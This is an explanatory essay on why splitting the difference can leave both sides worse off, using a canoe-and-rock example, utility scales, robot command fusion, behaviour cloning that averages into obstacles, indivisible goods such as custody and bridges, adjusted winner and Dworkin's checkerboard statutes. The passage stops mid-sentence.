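# When splitting the difference leaves everyone worse off: midpoints, lotteries and taking turns

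## What is being averaged when people split the difference

Splitting the difference means settling a disagreement at a point between the two sides. If a buyer offers 80 and a seller asks 100, they agree on 90. Couples do the same with holidays, unions and employers with wages, and lawyers with prison terms. The method is quick and looks fair, and each side usually does better than it would by losing outright. In some disagreements, though, splitting the difference leaves both sides worse off than if they had settled on either of the original demands.

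Ana and Ben are paddling a canoe towards a rock in the middle of a river. Ana would rather pass on the left, where there is shade, and Ben would rather pass on the right, where the water runs faster. Neither minds the other's side much, but if they average their two steering angles, they hit the rock.

The other case comes from *Efficient compromising* (Börgers and Postl, 2009). A couple must choose one restaurant. One partner likes the Italian best, then the English, then the Chinese, and the other ranks them in the opposite order. The English restaurant is the obvious compromise because neither partner ranks it last. Whether it is a good compromise depends on how strongly each of them feels about the three restaurants, which their rankings don't show.

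### The terms

An *option* is something the group could do, such as passing on the left, and the group carries out exactly one at a time. A person's *ideal point* is their favourite option, which for Ana is passing on the left. The *midpoint* is the average of the ideal points, which in this case is going straight ahead. A *middle option* is one that each side ranks below its own favourite but above the other side's, as both partners rank the English restaurant.

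People use "the middle" to mean both the midpoint and a middle option, which causes a good deal of confusion. Going straight ahead is the midpoint for the canoe, but it is not a middle option, because Ana and Ben both put it last. The English restaurant is a middle option, although nobody found it by averaging Italian food with Chinese.

A *lottery* is a choice among options by chance, with probabilities the parties agree on beforehand, such as a coin toss between left and right. An option is *worse for everyone* if there is another available option or lottery that every party prefers. Economists call this Pareto-dominated. Hitting the rock is worse for everyone because Ana and Ben would both rather go either left or right than hit it.

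A set of options is *convex* if every point between two of its members also belongs to it, like the settings on a dial. The courses that clear the rock form a *nonconvex* set, because some courses between left and right hit it. *Compromise by "Multimatum"* (Echenique and Núñez, 2026) defines a person's preferences as convex if, for any option, the options that the person likes at least as much form a convex set. Ana's preferences are not convex, because the courses she likes at least as much as Ben's side include the left and the right but not the courses between them that hit the rock.

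Finally, a good or a decision is *indivisible* if splitting it destroys it or its value. The standard example is the baby that King Solomon proposed to cut in half.

### A scale from 0 to 1

Measuring how good a middle option is requires a *utility*, not just a ranking. A utility is a number for how much a person values an option, scaled so that it also predicts their choices between gambles.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses a simple example to show how to find such a number. Someone ranks three holiday destinations, with Cardiff best, Bangkok second and Amsterdam last. They are offered either Bangkok for certain or a lottery that sends them to Cardiff or Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is adjusted until they no longer care which they get. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, and Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, the lottery is worth 1/4 ×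 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4, and so is Bangkok. The end numbers are arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok is worth 4, which is still three quarters of the way up the scale.

Börgers and Postl score each partner's own favourite as 1, the other partner's favourite as 0, and the middle option as *t*. A partner is then indifferent between having the middle option for sure and a gamble that gives their own favourite with probability *t* and the other partner's favourite otherwise. For a partner who most wants the Italian restaurant, *t* = 0.9 means the English one is nearly as good, while *t* = 0.1 means it is barely better than the other partner's favourite. The ranking is the same in both cases. Börgers and Postl didn't measure strength of preference by willingness to pay because they wanted a measure for situations in which money seems out of place. Spouses rarely pay each other to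 end a quarrel, and voters do not attach payments to their ballots.

Once t is known, any lottery over the three options has a value too. If a person gets their favourite with probability p and the middle with probability q, and the other side's favourite the rest of the time, their expected utility is

p + q·t.

The scale extends below 0 and above 1. For Ana, Ben's side of the river is at 0 and the rock is far below 0, because she would accept Ben's side for certain rather than run much risk of a crash.

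All this assumes that people judge a lottery only by its prizes and their chances. Someone who hates leaving things to chance, whatever the prizes, will accept the middle more readily than they would on its merits alone, so their t will appear higher than it is.

### What the scale leaves out

It is tempting to read two values of t side by side and conclude that one person wants something more than the other does. The scale does not support this. Suppose two travellers both put Bangkok at 3/4. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, for one of them the three cities might range from living hell to a dream come true, and for the other from bad to quite bad. Every choice they make, gambles included, could be the same. Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, quotes Jeremy Bentham on the point: adding up different people's happiness is like pretending "to add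 20 apples to 20 pears". (Bentham founded utilitarianism, which depends on exactly this kind of addition.)

Echenique and Núñez illustrate the difficulty with Caesar and Bibulus, consuls of Rome in 59 BC, who must agree on a policy x between 0 and 1. Caesar wants it low and has utility 1 − x; Bibulus wants it high and has utility √x. Although both utilities run from 0 to 1 and so look comparable, raising Caesar's from 0.8 to 1 lowers Bibulus's from about 0.4 to 0.

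The sum of the two utilities, (1 − x) + √x, is highest at x = 1/4. Doubling all of Bibulus's utilities changes only their unit, so he would still make the same choices, even between gambles. But the new sum, (1 − x) + 2√x, is highest at x = 1, his ideal point. The policy with the highest sum therefore depends on the unit chosen for Bibulus's utilities, and no observation of him could show which unit is right.

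Echenique and Núñez propose scoring each policy for each consul by the share of all possible policies that he likes no better than that one, then choosing the policy whose lower score is highest. If policies are counted by length along the line, this gives x = 1/2, the midpoint. That is a reasonable convention for fairness, but it does not measure how much either man cares, and it depends on how one counts the policies.

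They also write that any theory of compromise requires comparisons of utility between persons. This seems right for choosing among options that favour different people, but to rule out an option that is worse for everyone, each person only has to compare the options on their own scale. Ana and Ben can each compare the rock with the left side without knowing which of them would mind the crash more.

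### Three ways to balance interests

"Balancing the interests" of Ana and Ben can mean at least three operations. They can average the actions, here the steering angles. They can add up the utilities, scoring each course for Ana and for Ben and taking the one with the highest total. Or they can leave the options unchanged and divide the chances, or the time, among them.

| Operation | What goes into it | Where the canoe goes |
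| --- | --- | --- |
| Averaging the actions | Two steering angles | Straight ahead, onto the rock |
| Adding up the utilities | Each person's number for each course | Left or right, whichever has the higher total |
| Sharing out the chances | A probability for each side | Left or right, by a coin toss |
| Sharing out the time | A series of trips | Left on one trip, right on the next |

Only averaging the actions puts Ana and Ben on the rock. It ignores how much either of them likes the course in between, so it can't rule out a crash. Adding utilities takes this into account, and the rock loses however Ana's and Ben's utilities are weighted, because both of them prefer either side of the river. But the sum may well favor Ana's side on every trip, since it makes no provision for taking turns.

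Chances can be divided in any proportion even when the options can't, and Börgers and Postl treat probability almost as a currency. If a couple starts with a fifty-fifty toss between the Italian and the Chinese restaurant, and each partner gives up 20 percentage points of their favourite's chance, the English restaurant gets a 40 per cent chance and the other two keep 30 per cent each. For a partner with t = 3/4, this is worth 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.6, against 0.5 for the original toss. For a partner with t below 1/2, it would be a loss. Sharing out time works similarly but needs a decision that comes up again, as choosing a restaurant does and planning a wedding usually doesn't.

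### When splitting works

Most everyday compromises go well, and a shared thermostat illustrates why. Suppose one partner wants 18 degrees and the other 22, and each one's discomfort is the square of the distance from their ideal. Their total discomfort, (x − 18)² + (x − 22)², is lowest at x = 20, so averaging the two temperatures gives the same answer as maximising the sum of their utilities with equal weights. At 20 degrees each partner has a discomfort of 4, compared with 16 at the other's favourite, so t = 1 − 4/16 = 3/4. Both would prefer this to a coin toss between 18 and 22, which would be worth 1/2 to each.

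The value of t depends on squaring the distance. If discomfort grew in proportion to the distance, t would be 1/2, and the couple would have no reason to prefer 20 degrees to the toss. If the first degree away from the ideal spoiled most of the comfort and further degrees hardly mattered, t would fall below 1/2. In all these cases, each person's liking keeps falling with distance from a peak, a pattern economists call single-peaked preferences. This is enough to make the midpoint a middle option, but how good an option it is depends on how the liking falls off.

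Money is easier still. Two people who each want all of 100 pounds can take 50 each, and any other split is also possible. Most people would take 50 pounds for certain over a coin toss for 100, so t is above 1/2 for both.

Splitting the difference can therefore fail in two ways. The point in between may not exist or may be disastrous, as on the river. It may also be safe but give each side too little of what they wanted, as can happen to the couple in the English restaurant.

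### The argument to moderation

A better-known complaint about middles concerns the *argument to moderation*, or middle-ground fallacy, which logic textbooks describe as concluding that a position is correct because it lies between two others. William Hazlitt mocked it in *On common-place critics* in 1816 by describing a critic who believes that "truth lies in the middle, between the extremes of right and wrong".

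*False Compromise*, a Palomar College teaching page on fallacies, gives an example from American public radio. In August 2019, forecasters expected Hurricane Dorian to make landfall anywhere between Miami and Charleston, and someone asked whether this meant it would probably hit Jacksonville, roughly halfway along the coast. The range meant that nobody yet knew where the storm would land, and being halfway put Jacksonville in no extra danger.

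The fallacy is a mistake about what is true, and better evidence corrects it. Ana and Ben don't make this mistake. They can agree exactly on where the rock is and know each other's wishes perfectly, and still steer into it if they settle disagreements by averaging the angles, so they need a different rule. A middle chosen because of the fallacy can still be a good one. A couple who set the thermostat to 20 because they think the middle is always right have reasoned poorly but will be comfortable anyway.

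The two errors reinforce each other, since people seem to favour middle options before looking closely at them. Nikolova and Lamberton (2016), in *Men and the Middle*, describe a robust tendency of individuals to choose compromise options, and they found the same tendency in pairs of two women and in mixed pairs. It was weaker in pairs of men, unless they first had a chance to signal their masculinity to each other. The experiments in *Dyadic Compromise Effect* found a preference for the middle among students and among married couples choosing retirement investments. In this kind of research, "compromise" means a product with middling features, which need not lie between two people's favourites, and preferring such products may be quite sensible. Still, a pair who favour the middle out of habit are less likely to check what t is.

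Politicians sometimes defend a measure by showing that it satisfies none of the opposing parties. This is called the middle-ground argument in the entry on moderation in a dictionary of argumentation from ICAR, a French research laboratory. An example is the claim that a policy must be good because the far right and the far left both attack it. But we would expect both sides to complain whether each had given up something worth giving up or the compromise had left them both worse off.

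## Why the midpoint between two good actions can be bad

We can use utilities to measure how badly averaging serves Ana and Ben. Let x be the canoe's position across the river, with 0 in the middle, negative numbers to the left and positive numbers to the right. The rock fills the stretch between −1 and 1. Ana most wants to pass at x = −2 and loses one point of utility for every unit away from it, so her utility is 10 − |x + 2|. Ben most wants to pass at x = 2, and his utility is 10 − |x − 2|. Both lose a further 100 points if the canoe hits the rock.

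| Position x | Ana | Ben | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 (Ana's favourite) | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| −1 (left edge of the rock) | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| 0 (midpoint) | −92 | −92 | −184 |
| 1 (right edge of the rock) | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| 2 (Ben's favourite) | 6 | 10 | 16 |

Without the rock, the midpoint would give each of them 8, halfway between the 10 they get on their own side and the 6 they get on the other's, so t would be 1/2. With the rock, the midpoint gives each of them −92, so t is (−92 − 6)/(10 − 6) = −24.5. Ana would rather let Ben have his side for certain than try for her own if trying carried more than about a 4 per cent chance of ending up at the midpoint.

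Giving Ana or Ben more say does not help much. If Ana's steering angle has weight w and Ben's has weight 1 − w, the canoe ends up at x = 2 − 4w. This is inside the rock for every w between 1/4 and 3/4, so they crash even if Ana's angle counts twice as much as Ben's.

Ana and Ben can still reach a good compromise by passing just to the left of the rock, at x = −1, where Ana gets 9 and Ben gets 7. That is one point less for Ana and one more for Ben than on Ana's favourite course. Passing just to the right, at x = 1, gives Ana 7 and Ben 9. The rock rules out only the courses near the middle, but these include the even split, so Ana and Ben now have to decide who gets the 9.

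Passing at the edge is also risky. If they have a probability p of hitting the rock at x = −1, Ben's expected utility there is about 7 − 100p, which is better than 6 only if p is below 1 per cent. If p is higher than that, Ben would rather take Ana's favourite course, which stays well clear of the rock.

### When the midpoint is safe

Two assumptions are enough to rule out a crash of this kind. One is that the options form a convex set. The other is that each person's preferences are *quasi-concave*, which means that an option lying between two others is never worse for that person than the worse of the two. In symbols, for any options a and b and any λ between 0 and 1,

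u(λa + (1 − λ)b) ≥ min(u(a), u(b)).

This is what Echenique and Núñez call convex preferences, written in terms of utility. When the options lie along a line, it means that as you move along the line, a person's utility never rises again once it starts to fall.

Now let a be Ana's ideal point and b be Ben's. Under the two assumptions, neither of them likes the midpoint less than the other's ideal point. The proof takes two lines:

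1. The options form a convex set, so the midpoint m = (a + b)/2 is one of them.
2. By quasi-concavity, Ana's utility at m is at least the smaller of u(a) and u(b), which is u(b) because a is her favourite; the same argument with the names swapped covers Ben.

The argument also works for unequal weights. Repeating it shows that, in larger groups, the average of everyone's ideal points is at least as good for each person as whichever of those points they like least.

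This fairly weak guarantee keeps t from falling below 0, but a midpoint with t = 0.01 is hardly better than giving in. Guaranteeing a t of at least 1/2 requires utility to be *concave*, meaning that a midpoint's utility is never below the average of the utilities at the two ends. Ana's utility without the rock only just meets this standard.

The guarantee also covers only how the midpoint compares with the two ideal points, and another option may be better. Suppose Ana wants to start a paddling trip at 8 and paddle for two hours, while Ben wants to start at 10 and paddle for four. Ana cares mainly about the start, so her displeasure is 10 times the squared difference in starting time plus the squared difference in length. Ben cares mainly about the length, so his displeasure is the squared difference in starting time plus 10 times the squared difference in length. At the midpoint, they leave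 at 9 and paddle for three hours, and each has a displeasure of 10 + 1 = 11. If they leave at 8 and paddle for four hours, each has a displeasure of only 4. Both assumptions hold here, and the midpoint is far better for each of them than giving in, which would mean a displeasure of 44. But it is still worse for both than the trade, in which each gets their way on what matters most to them.

### What goes wrong without the assumptions

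Suppose first that there is a gap between the options. Two colleagues want to travel to work together, and buses leave at 8.00 and 9.00. One prefers the earlier bus and the other the later one, but both would happily take a bus at 8.30. Their preferences are well behaved, but the midpoint isn't an option. If they notice this and pick one of the two buses, no harm is done. If they turn up at 8.30 as agreed, they wait half an hour for the 9.00 bus, which the colleague who preferred it could have caught without getting up early.

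Coffee illustrates the other failure. It is easy to make at any temperature between iced and hot, so the options are convex. But many people who like their coffee hot would rank iced second and lukewarm last. If one person likes it hot, another likes it iced, and both like lukewarm least, averaging the temperatures gives both their last choice.

If we count only the courses that clear the rock, there is a gap in Ana and Ben's options. We can instead count every course they could steer and treat the rock as a dip in their preferences. This second description is more useful for spotting the danger, because nothing physically stops them from steering at the rock.

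The midpoint can be worse for both people even if only one of them would rather give in than accept it. Suppose Ana wants hot coffee and Ben wants iced. Ana can't stand lukewarm coffee and would rather drink iced, while Ben doesn't mind lukewarm. Iced coffee is still better than lukewarm for both of them, because Ana prefers it and it is Ben's favourite. In general, if either person would rather concede than accept the midpoint, conceding is better for both, because the other person gets their first choice. So before splitting the difference, it helps to ask each side privately whether it would rather give in.

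The two assumptions guarantee that the midpoint is safe, but it can also be safe when there is a gap or a dip. For example, if the rock lay between −1.8 and −0.8, the canoe could go straight down the middle.

### A vehicle that scores every turn

Robot builders face the same problem, because different parts of a robot's software often call for different movements at once. One module follows the road, another avoids obstacles, and a third heads for the goal. Many early designs ranked the modules in a fixed order, and the highest-ranked module with a command controlled the robot.

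Kaminka's lecture notes *Command and Behavior Fusion* show what is lost by considering only the best heading for each purpose. Suppose the best heading for avoiding an obstacle is 90 degrees, though anything from 20 to 160 would do, and the best heading for reaching the goal is 0 degrees, though anything from −30 to 30 would do. Headings between 20 and 30 degrees serve both purposes, but each module's best heading is unacceptable for the other, so giving either one priority fails. Averaging the two best headings gives 45 degrees, which is better for each purpose than the other's best heading but still too far from the goal. The midpoint fails even though there is no rock in this case and each range of acceptable headings is unbroken.

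*DAMN* (Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation; Rosenblatt, 1997) described a way of combining modules "without the need to average commands". By 1995 the system was steering Carnegie Mellon University's Navlab vehicles. Each module gives every steering command a vote between −1 and +1. The goal-seeking votes are highest for the turn toward the goal and taper off on both sides. The obstacle-avoidance votes are strongly negative for turns that would cause an immediate collision, and less negative for a distant collision or a near miss. An arbiter multiplies each module's votes by a weight, adds them up for each command and finds the highest total.

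In one example, the desired curvature (how sharply the vehicle should turn) is 0.040 for one module and 0.000, or straight ahead, for the other. The average would be 0.020, but the summed votes are highest at 0.035. The arbiter smooths the totals, fits a parabola around the peak, and sends the command 0.033.

That command still lies between the two desired ones, so adding votes can still produce a compromise, but the arbiter chooses it only after looking at the votes for it. If an obstacle were in the way at 0.033, strong negative votes would lower the total there and another command would have the highest total. Smoothing mixes the totals of neighbouring commands, so it could in principle blur a very narrow band of bad ones, but the votes against near misses make each band wider.

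The four safe courses in the canoe's table tie at a total of 16, so Ana and Ben would still need another way to choose among them.

Kaminka gives a small example in which the sum finds a middle option:

| Heading | Votes for avoiding the obstacle | Votes for reaching the goal | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −20° | −20 | +25 | +5 |
| 20° | −10 | +5 | −5 |
| 30° | +30 | +10 | +40 |
| 160° | +60 | −30 | +30 |

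The heading of 30 degrees wins although it has only the second-highest vote in each column. The two favourites are 160 and −20 degrees, and their average, 70 degrees, isn't on the list. But the result depends on the weights. If the votes for avoiding the obstacle count double and the votes for reaching the goal count half, as might make sense close to an obstacle, 160 degrees wins with 105. With the weights reversed, −20 degrees wins with 40. The Navlab system seems to have been less sensitive to the weights. It reached its goals without hitting anything both when obstacle avoidance had a weight of 0.75 and goal seeking 0.25, and when the weights were 0.9 and 0.1.

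Speed is a harder case. Kaminka points out that if a distant goal calls for driving fast and a nearby obstacle calls for stopping, a robot that compromises between the two may not slow down enough. The Navlab system avoided this by using a different rule for speed. Each speed module proposed the highest speed its constraints allowed, and the arbiter chose the lowest of these speeds, which satisfied every module's constraints.

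Kaminka also warns that a compromise must set speed and heading together. Otherwise the robot might take its heading from one module and its speed from another, and drive at a speed that is safe only on the other route. Ana and Ben, by contrast, could settle the starting time and length of their trip separately because neither choice affected how good the other was.

Some robots do add up the movements directly. In the *potential fields* method, each module contributes an imaginary force, and the robot moves in the direction of the combined force. The goal pulls the robot forward, an obstacle pushes it back, and the robot gets stuck where the two forces cancel. A random push can free it but makes its path unstable. Kaminka reports that Balch and Arkin found a simple remedy, adding a force that repels the robot from places it has already visited.

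### Learning from demonstrations that disagree

Training can also introduce averaging, even if nobody chose it to settle disagreements. In *behaviour cloning*, engineers record what skilled people do and train a neural network to predict each recorded action from what the person could see. The training usually minimises the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions.

Suppose half the demonstrators passed the rock at −2 and the other half at 2. From upstream the situation looks the same in every recording, so a network that gives one answer per situation has to settle on a single position y. Its average squared error is

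½(y + 2)² + ½(y − 2)² = y² + 4.

The error is lowest at y = 0, the course that hits the rock, where it is 4. At −2 or 2, the courses people actually took, it is 8. The formula uses squared distance as a stand-in for how bad an action is, and it has no term for hitting the rock.

The same thing happens with any set of demonstrations, because the mean of a set of numbers is the number with the smallest average squared distance to them. The canoe can still hit the rock when the split is uneven. If 70 per cent of the demonstrators go left, the mean is −0.8, which is inside the rock.

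Machado and Antonelo (2026) make the same point in *Diffusion-2BC*, a paper on automated driving. At a junction where some drivers turn left and others right, the prediction that minimises squared error is the mean, which may not match anything a driver did. They add that a real network may instead converge on one of the two turns. They count this as a failure too, because they want a system that reproduces the variety in human driving, but always going left is fine for someone who only wants to get past the rock.

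*Behavior Transformers* (Shafiullah, Cui and colleagues, 2022) gives one of the cleaner demonstrations. It used two hundred recorded journeys around a simulated block, some turning left and some right, and a network trained on them with squared error gave an action of zero. But in a driving simulator, where a hundred demonstrations took a car around a building in two distinct ways, a network trained on squared error still reached the goal 98 per cent of the time, matching the more elaborate method the paper proposes. The network could have achieved this by settling on one way around, since the test counted only arrivals and not variety.

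In *Manipulate by Seeing*, Wang, Dasari and colleagues (2023) tested a problem very similar to the canoe problem on a real robot arm, which had to push an object to a target with an obstacle in between. They collected 100 demonstrations, half going left around the obstacle and half going right, and gave each method 20 trials. Plain regression failed every time because it pushed the object straight ahead into the obstacle. It had succeeded 70 per cent of the time on an ordinary pushing task without the obstacle, also with 100 demonstrations, so poor pushing alone doesn't explain the failures.

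Wang and colleagues' method succeeded in 95 per cent of the trials. It draws candidate actions from the training data, predicts where each would lead, and carries out the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. A reinforcement-learning method, which estimates the value of each action, succeeded in 90 per cent. Like the vote-summing arbiter, both methods score whole actions and pick one. Twenty trials are too few to distinguish 95 from 90 per cent, but plenty to distinguish either from zero.

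### Newer evidence, and how common the problem is

Experiments on a surgical robot in 2026 gave the same result. People had demonstrated two ways for the robot to grasp tissue. The average of the two led into a delicate area that the robot was supposed to avoid, and plain regression took it there in all 20 attempts. A *generative* policy, which turns random noise into an action, succeeded in 19 of 20. Another policy had settled on just one of the two ways during training, and it succeeded in 17. So the robot didn't need to learn both ways, as long as it avoided mixing them.

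Generative policies can have a milder form of the problem. If a policy uses a smooth function to turn random numbers into routes, some numbers between those that give "left" and those that give "right" must give something in between. These are rare only if the output changes very sharply from one route to the other. The same researchers tested this in simulated navigation tasks, where plain regression never succeeded. On two tasks with few routes, the generative policy switched sharply between routes and succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time. On two tasks with 16 routes each, it switched more gradually. It learned nearly all the routes, but its success rates were only 47 and 41 per cent because many of its outputs fell between routes.

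On the standard simulated benchmarks, robots trained on squared error don't constantly drive into things, probably because the demonstrators usually act alike in similar situations. To measure how much demonstrators disagree, the researchers took a moment in one recording, found similar moments in other recordings, and counted the distinct courses of action that followed. On artificial tasks with a known number of routes, their count was very close to correct. On the standard benchmarks, they mostly found only one course of action.

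| Task | Average number of distinct courses, looking 30 actions ahead | Plain regression | Best generative policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push-T (pushing a T-shaped block) | 1.01 | 0.72 of 1 | 0.83 of 1 |
| LIBERO (mixed manipulation tasks) | 1.03 | 94% | 97% |
| Meta-World (mixed manipulation tasks) | 1.07 | 58% | 74% |
| UR3 BlockPush (pushing two blocks) | 1.16 | 1.99 of 2 | 1.92 of 2 |
| Kitchen (four household tasks) | 1.23 | 2.76 of 4 | 3.21 of 4 |
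| Tissue grasping on the real robot | 2.27 | 0% | 95% |

Plain regression is competitive on most of the simulated tasks and best on one, even though the last column shows the best of several rivals each time. It falls well behind on Meta-World, but the demonstrations there hardly ever disagree, so averaging between routes can't explain much of the gap. *Much Ado About Noising*, another 2026 study, made a broad comparison on common benchmarks and similarly concluded that generative policies do not owe their success to capturing several different ways of acting. It argues that they succeed because they compute their answer in several steps and are trained on the intermediate steps.

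The failures on the obstacle and tissue tasks still stand. These results mean that a good score on a standard benchmark is poor evidence that a method can handle a fork, since the benchmark may contain almost none. However, a task built around a fork will make the problem look more common than it is.

How much demonstrators disagree also depends on how far ahead one looks. In the tissue task, the average number of distinct courses was about 1.5 over the next 10 actions and 2.3 over the next 30. Disagreement may be concentrated at the few moments when a person commits to one side. Nearly everyone whose canoe was already well to the left carried on to the left, so the average from that position is a sensible course. A robot that frequently recalculates its course from new observations can therefore get past a fork if a small error first moves it off the centre line, provided it doesn't then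 keep switching between left and right. But frequent recalculation isn't always enough. The arm in Wang and colleagues' experiment computed its actions from the current camera image, and with plain regression it still pushed the object into the obstacle.

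## Goods, projects and principles that cannot be divided

In the river example, a hazard lies between two good courses. Many other disputes are over a single thing that both sides want, and splitting it can ruin it even without such a hazard.

Half of a sum of money usually has a value t of at least 1/2 on the scale from 0 to 1, but half of something else can be worth far less. This can happen for four different reasons, and the remedy depends on which one applies.

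### Why half can be worth less than half

The simplest reason not to divide something is that cutting it destroys it. In the First Book of Kings (chapter 3), two women have each had a son, and one of the boys dies. Both women claim the survivor. King Solomon calls for a sword and proposes to give each of them half. One woman begs him to let her rival have the boy, and the other is content to see him cut in two. Solomon gives him to the woman who begged. Domitrovich (2019) notes in *Best Interests of Children in the Courts* that the story is one of the earliest known accounts of a custody dispute.

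In the judgment of Solomon, if the mother values raising her son at 1 and her rival's raising him at 0, she might value cutting him in half at −1,000. Her rival seems willing to have him cut in half. But as with the lukewarm coffee, as long as one of them would rather give in, splitting is worse for both, because the other would then get everything she asked for.

Solomon's threat to cut the child in two is of little use as a general method for settling custody. Strauss and Strauss, in a review of *Beyond the Best Interests of the Child*, call his problem the easy case, because only one of the women had a just claim and he had the advantage of surprise. A false claimant who had heard the story would know to give the child up at once.

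Other things are worthless until they are complete. Suppose a county has 10 million pounds, the cost of one bridge, and two villages each want the bridge at their end of the valley. A village gets 30 points of benefit from a bridge at its own end, 18 from one at the other end, and nothing from half a bridge. If the county gives each village 5 million, t is (0 − 18)/(30 − 18) = −1.5, so each village would be better off letting the other have all the money. The calculation changes if more money will arrive next year, because the county can then finish a half-built bridge, or if 5 million will buy a useful footbridge.

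Cutlery can also lose value when it is divided, even if no piece is damaged, because knives are not much use without forks. Suppose a set of twelve knives and twelve forks is worth 100 to each member of a separating couple, the knives alone 10, and the forks alone 15. If one takes the knives and the other takes the forks, t is 0.1 for the first and 0.15 for the second. Unlike a pair of shoes, the cutlery can instead be divided into two smaller sets, each with six knives and six forks. If a set for six is worth 60 to each of them, perhaps because they seldom have more than five guests, t is 0.6 for both.

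Finally, some rules are useful mainly because everyone follows the same one. Suppose a country that drives on the left merges with one that drives on the right. People get 10 points if the whole country adopts their side of the road and 8 if it adopts the other side. Letting each driver choose would be worth −100 to everyone. Keeping the old rule in each half might be worth 6, because of queues and accidents at the old border. Even this split has a t of (6 − 8)/(10 − 8) = −1, so both groups would rather switch sides than keep it.

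### What money can do

Money can make up for many of these losses because people can divide it even when they can't divide the thing they are arguing about. Suppose Clara and Dora inherit a piano worth 1,000 pounds to Clara and 600 to Dora. A coin toss for it is worth 500 to Clara and 300 to Dora. If Clara takes the piano and pays Dora 400, Clara is 600 pounds better off and Dora 400. Any payment between 300 and 500 pounds is better for both than the toss.

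When several things are in dispute, they can partly compensate for one another. Steven Brams and Alan Taylor designed a procedure for this called *adjusted winner*, which never splits more than one item. Each of two parties secretly distributes 100 points over the items. Suppose Maya and Tom are separating and give these points:

| Item | Maya | Tom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| House | 60 | 40 |
| Car | 35 | 15 |
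| Cabin | 5 | 45 |

Each item first goes to whoever gave it more points, so Maya gets the house and the car, worth 95 to her, and Tom gets the cabin, worth 45 to him. Since Maya is ahead, she transfers items to Tom, starting with the one that has the lowest ratio of her points to his. This is the house, at 60/40 = 1.5, compared with 35/15 ≈ 2.3 for the car. Giving up the whole house would put Tom ahead, so they split it. With half the house each, Maya has 35 + 30 = 65 and Tom has 45 + 20 = 65. If they had split every item equally, each would have had 50.

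Neither would swap shares, and any other division that is better for one is worse for the other. But the procedure may select an item that they can't split. Maya and Tom can sell the house and divide the money, but they couldn't do that with a dog. If neither will sell, Maya can take the house and Tom everything else, which gives each 60.

Adjusted winner also assumes that a collection is worth the sum of its items, which is false for items used together, such as knives and forks. Someone who knows the other party's points can also gain by misstating their own. Researchers have applied the procedure to past disputes, including the Camp David negotiations between Egypt and Israel and a 1980 American divorce case, but nobody seems to have used it to settle an ongoing dispute.

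Kapeller and Steinerberger (2017), in *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem*, imagine a couple who will divide their property by an agreed rule once a court has decided who owns a vase. They assume the court is free and rules at random, with each spouse equally likely to win. The ruling still changes the position from which the couple bargain over the rest of their property.

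In one example, the couple use a rule by the mathematician John Nash, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains from reaching an agreement. The rule already gives one spouse the largest possible share, so a win in court can't raise it, but a loss can lower it. If each ruling shifts the starting position by a small amount ε, that spouse loses about 0.35ε on average and the other gains about 0.17ε. The other spouse therefore has a reason to go back to court about the cutlery.

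People can sometimes share a cost even when only one of them can be responsible for it. In *Taming Chance*, the Norwegian political theorist Jon Elster (1987) discusses two men who are equally likely to be the father of a child, a problem that genetic testing has since made rare. American precedents suggested that one man should bear the whole cost of support, while Swedish courts made the two share it. Suppose support costs 100 a week and hardship equals the square of the payment. If one man pays everything, the total hardship is 10,000, but if each pays 50, it is 5,000. Sharing guarantees that the wrong man pays half, but it does less harm. Elster would extend the method to unequal chances, so that a man with a 20 per cent chance of being the father might pay 20 per cent.

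Compensation fails when the person who values the thing most has no money, when the law forbids the trade, as it does for votes and kidneys in most countries, or when the parties find the offer insulting. A parent who offered 50,000 pounds for sole custody would probably damage their own case, and the other parent would have trouble explaining to the child why they had accepted. A payment between parents also doesn't address the child's own interests.

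### Custody without an answer

Courts in most Western countries decide custody by the best interests of the child, which usually means asking which parent is fitter. Elster argues that this question usually has no answer because, except in the few cases with evidence of neglect, abuse or psychiatric disorder, nobody can confidently say how a child would fare with each parent, or how to weigh one kind of good upbringing against another. Mnookin (2014), a law professor who had made a similar complaint in 1975, thought it was still just as relevant.

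Elster's stronger argument is that trying to find out which parent is better harms the child, because a contested case makes the parents more hostile to each other. Suppose a child would be 10 points better off with the better parent than with the other, and a year of hearings raises the court's chance of identifying the better parent from 50 to 70 per cent. The hearings then benefit the child by 2 points on average. If a year of hostility harms the child by more than that, the court should use a quicker method, even though it will choose the worse parent more often.

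In *Solomonic Judgements*, Elster (1989) considers three quick methods of deciding child custody: a presumption in favour of the mother, a strong presumption in favour of whichever parent has done most of the caring, and a coin toss. He thinks the two presumptions may be better in the short and medium term but that there is a case for the coin in the long term. David Chambers, an American law professor, had already called tossing a coin callous and an evasion of responsibility.

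A coin toss would also affect how parents bargain before they reach court. A parent who doesn't much want custody could threaten to insist on a toss unless the other gave up the house. A presumption in favour of the main carer weakens this threat, at least when both parents know who that is. Parents can also take turns by dividing the child's time, if they are able to cooperate.

### Laws that split a principle

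A country needs one rule about which side to drive on because cars would otherwise collide. Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, argued in *Law's Empire* (1986) that people also object to splitting some rules even when splitting them would cause no accidents. Suppose half a country thinks abortion is murder and the other half thinks women have a right to it. Parliament could make abortion a crime for women born in even-numbered years and allow it for women born in odd-numbered years. Dworkin called this a *checkerboard* statute, a law that settles a moral dispute by treating like cases differently.

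If each side cares only about how many abortions take place, opponents of abortion rate a complete ban at 1, no ban at 0 and the checkerboard law at about 1/2. The other side rates no ban at 1, a complete ban at 0 and the checkerboard law at about 1/2, so both sides prefer the law to total defeat. Yet Dworkin expected most of his readers to reject it out of hand, and he wanted to know why.

He first considered fairness, meaning that everyone's opinion has its due influence. Fairness favours the law, since each half of the country gets half of what it wants. He then considered justice, meaning the right outcome for individuals. Each side thinks the law is unjust, but less unjust than defeat, so justice gives them no shared reason to rule out such laws in advance. An arbitrary line isn't enough to condemn the law either. If rescuers can free only some of a tyrant's prisoners, they should still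 free some, even though luck would decide who gets out.

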